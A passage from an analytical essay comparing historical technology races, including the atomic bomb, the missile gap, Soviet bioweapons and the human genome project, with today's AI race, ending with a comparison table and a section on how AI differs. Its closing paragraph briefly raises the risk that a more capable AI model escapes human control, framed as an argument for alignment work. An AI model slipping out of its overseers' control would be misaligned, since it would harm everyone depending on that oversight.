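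The public project's leaders feared that a company would control basic knowledge about the human body. They moved their deadline up to 2003, concentrated the work in their largest centres, and decided to produce a rough draft first. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding within days of Venter's announcement. Both sides presented drafts at the White House in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its old schedule.

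This time the rival was real, and speeding up achieved much of its purpose. Celera let academics use its data free for research, but companies had to pay for access and negotiate over any product they developed. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it, and all were gone by 2003. Under the public project's original timetable, they could have covered more genes for longer.

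*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), by the economist Heidi Williams, compares later publications and medical tests for genes that Celera had sequenced first with those for genes that were already public. Celera's restrictions reduced research and product development on the affected genes by about 20% to 30%, and the effect lasted after the restrictions had ended. A delay of at most about two years therefore did substantial harm, which supports the decision to hurry. Her estimate does not count the benefit of Celera's entry, which pushed the public project to finish sooner. In later work with Bhaven Sampat, Williams found that gene patents had little or no such effect on average, so the damage seems to have come from Celera's particular terms.

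Haste made the 2000 draft of the human genome worse. It covered about 90% of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps, but scientists could fill most of them over the next three years, and nobody was in danger in the meantime. Once the sequence was online, Celera could no longer make it private. A careful AI developer that finishes first has no such guarantee, because its safe model does not stop another company from building a dangerous one.

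### The five cases compared

| Case | What the faster side believed | What was true | Did speed prevent the feared outcome? | What it cost | After the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, United States | Germany was racing to build one | Germany made no serious attempt | There was nothing to prevent | An earlier bomb and arms race | The project continued, and one scientist left |
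| ICBMs, United States | Hundreds of Soviet missiles would soon be ready | The Soviet Union had about four | There was nothing to prevent | An earlier and larger missile build-up | The build-up continued |
| Hydrogen bomb, United States | The Soviet Union could and would build one | It had been working on one since 1948 | It prevented a Soviet lead, but not a Soviet bomb | Larger arsenals and fallout from tests | The belief was correct |
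| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | The United States was cheating on the treaty | It had ended its programme | There was nothing to prevent | A vast illegal programme and a fatal leak | Officially ended in 1992 |
| Human genome, public project | A company would restrict the sequence | Celera did restrict it for a time | Largely | A rougher first draft | The belief was correct |

The belief about the rival was wrong in three of the five cases, but this is weak evidence of how often such beliefs are wrong. Even if the five were a random sample of technology races, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample is not random, and three of the cases involve the same two governments during the Cold War. The cases are also not independent, because the American bomb project gave the Soviet Union a reason to build a bomb and much of the design.

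Writers also choose cases that make a point. A reader told Belfield that he had drawn his lessons from two mistaken races and mentioned the opposite error, underestimating a rival, only in passing. American experts made that error when they expected the Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and again when they missed most of the Soviet germ programme for two decades. Belfield agreed that his essay could not show which error is more common, and said he had meant it as a cautionary tale. Other cases never reach the history books, because a government that sensibly ignores a false alarm starts no arms race for anyone to study.

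Belfield's estimates of a decade for the atomic bomb and five years for ICBMs are uncertain too. They are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and the first depends on what the United States would have done without the Second World War. The table's assessments of past decisions also rely on facts that nobody had at the time. Racing as a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never materializes, but not once the danger is known to have passed.

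The most useful evidence comes from projects that continued after the fears that justified them had gone, as the atomic bomb and ICBM programmes did. By then each had staff, money and new purposes, and officials made sure that Rotblat's colleagues did not hear his argument for leaving the bomb project. People who support an AI sprint only because of a particular rival should expect the same pressures to continue if that rival turns out not to be racing.

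### How AI differs

Governments started the weapons races and could have waited, but the AI race is led by private companies that already spend on a scale Belfield reserved for a national emergency. He defined a sprint as spending 0.4% of American GDP a year, the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, or about $84 billion when he wrote. The 2025 spending plans of the four biggest American cloud companies exceeded that share, at about 1% of GDP, though not all of that was for frontier AI.

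American companies therefore do not need to ask whether the others are racing. A mistake like the missile gap is much more likely with China, where the evidence of a crash programme is weak. But a race can be unnecessary even when everyone's beliefs are true, as in the stag hunt described earlier. Better intelligence would not end such a race, because it would only confirm what each company already believes. The companies would need an agreement, or evidence that the others would slow down if one did.

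Checking on a rival is harder with AI in some ways. A satellite can photograph a data centre, as it can a launch site, but the picture does not show whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. The Americans took nearly four years to correct their December 1957 estimate of Soviet missiles, and a similar delay today would be far longer than any lead in AI. But AI companies publish research and sell their models, so outsiders can test much of what a rival has built, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile.

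Rivals also copy AI advances faster than they copied the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union needed four years and a network of spies to match the first American bomb, while Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. A developer that rushes ahead therefore keeps its lead for less time, and it shows the others sooner what is possible. The public genome project had the same problem on a small scale, since Celera could use everything it released.

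The largest difference is that AI may itself be the danger. Some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Belfield lists Heisenberg's inability to rule this out among Germany's reasons for not trying to build a bomb. Before their first test, the Americans used physics they understood well to calculate that it could not happen. AI developers have no comparable calculation to show that a more capable model will stay under control. The United States won the race for the atomic bomb and got a weapon that did nothing until someone decided to use it. The winner of a race to superintelligence would have that much control only if its alignment work had succeeded.
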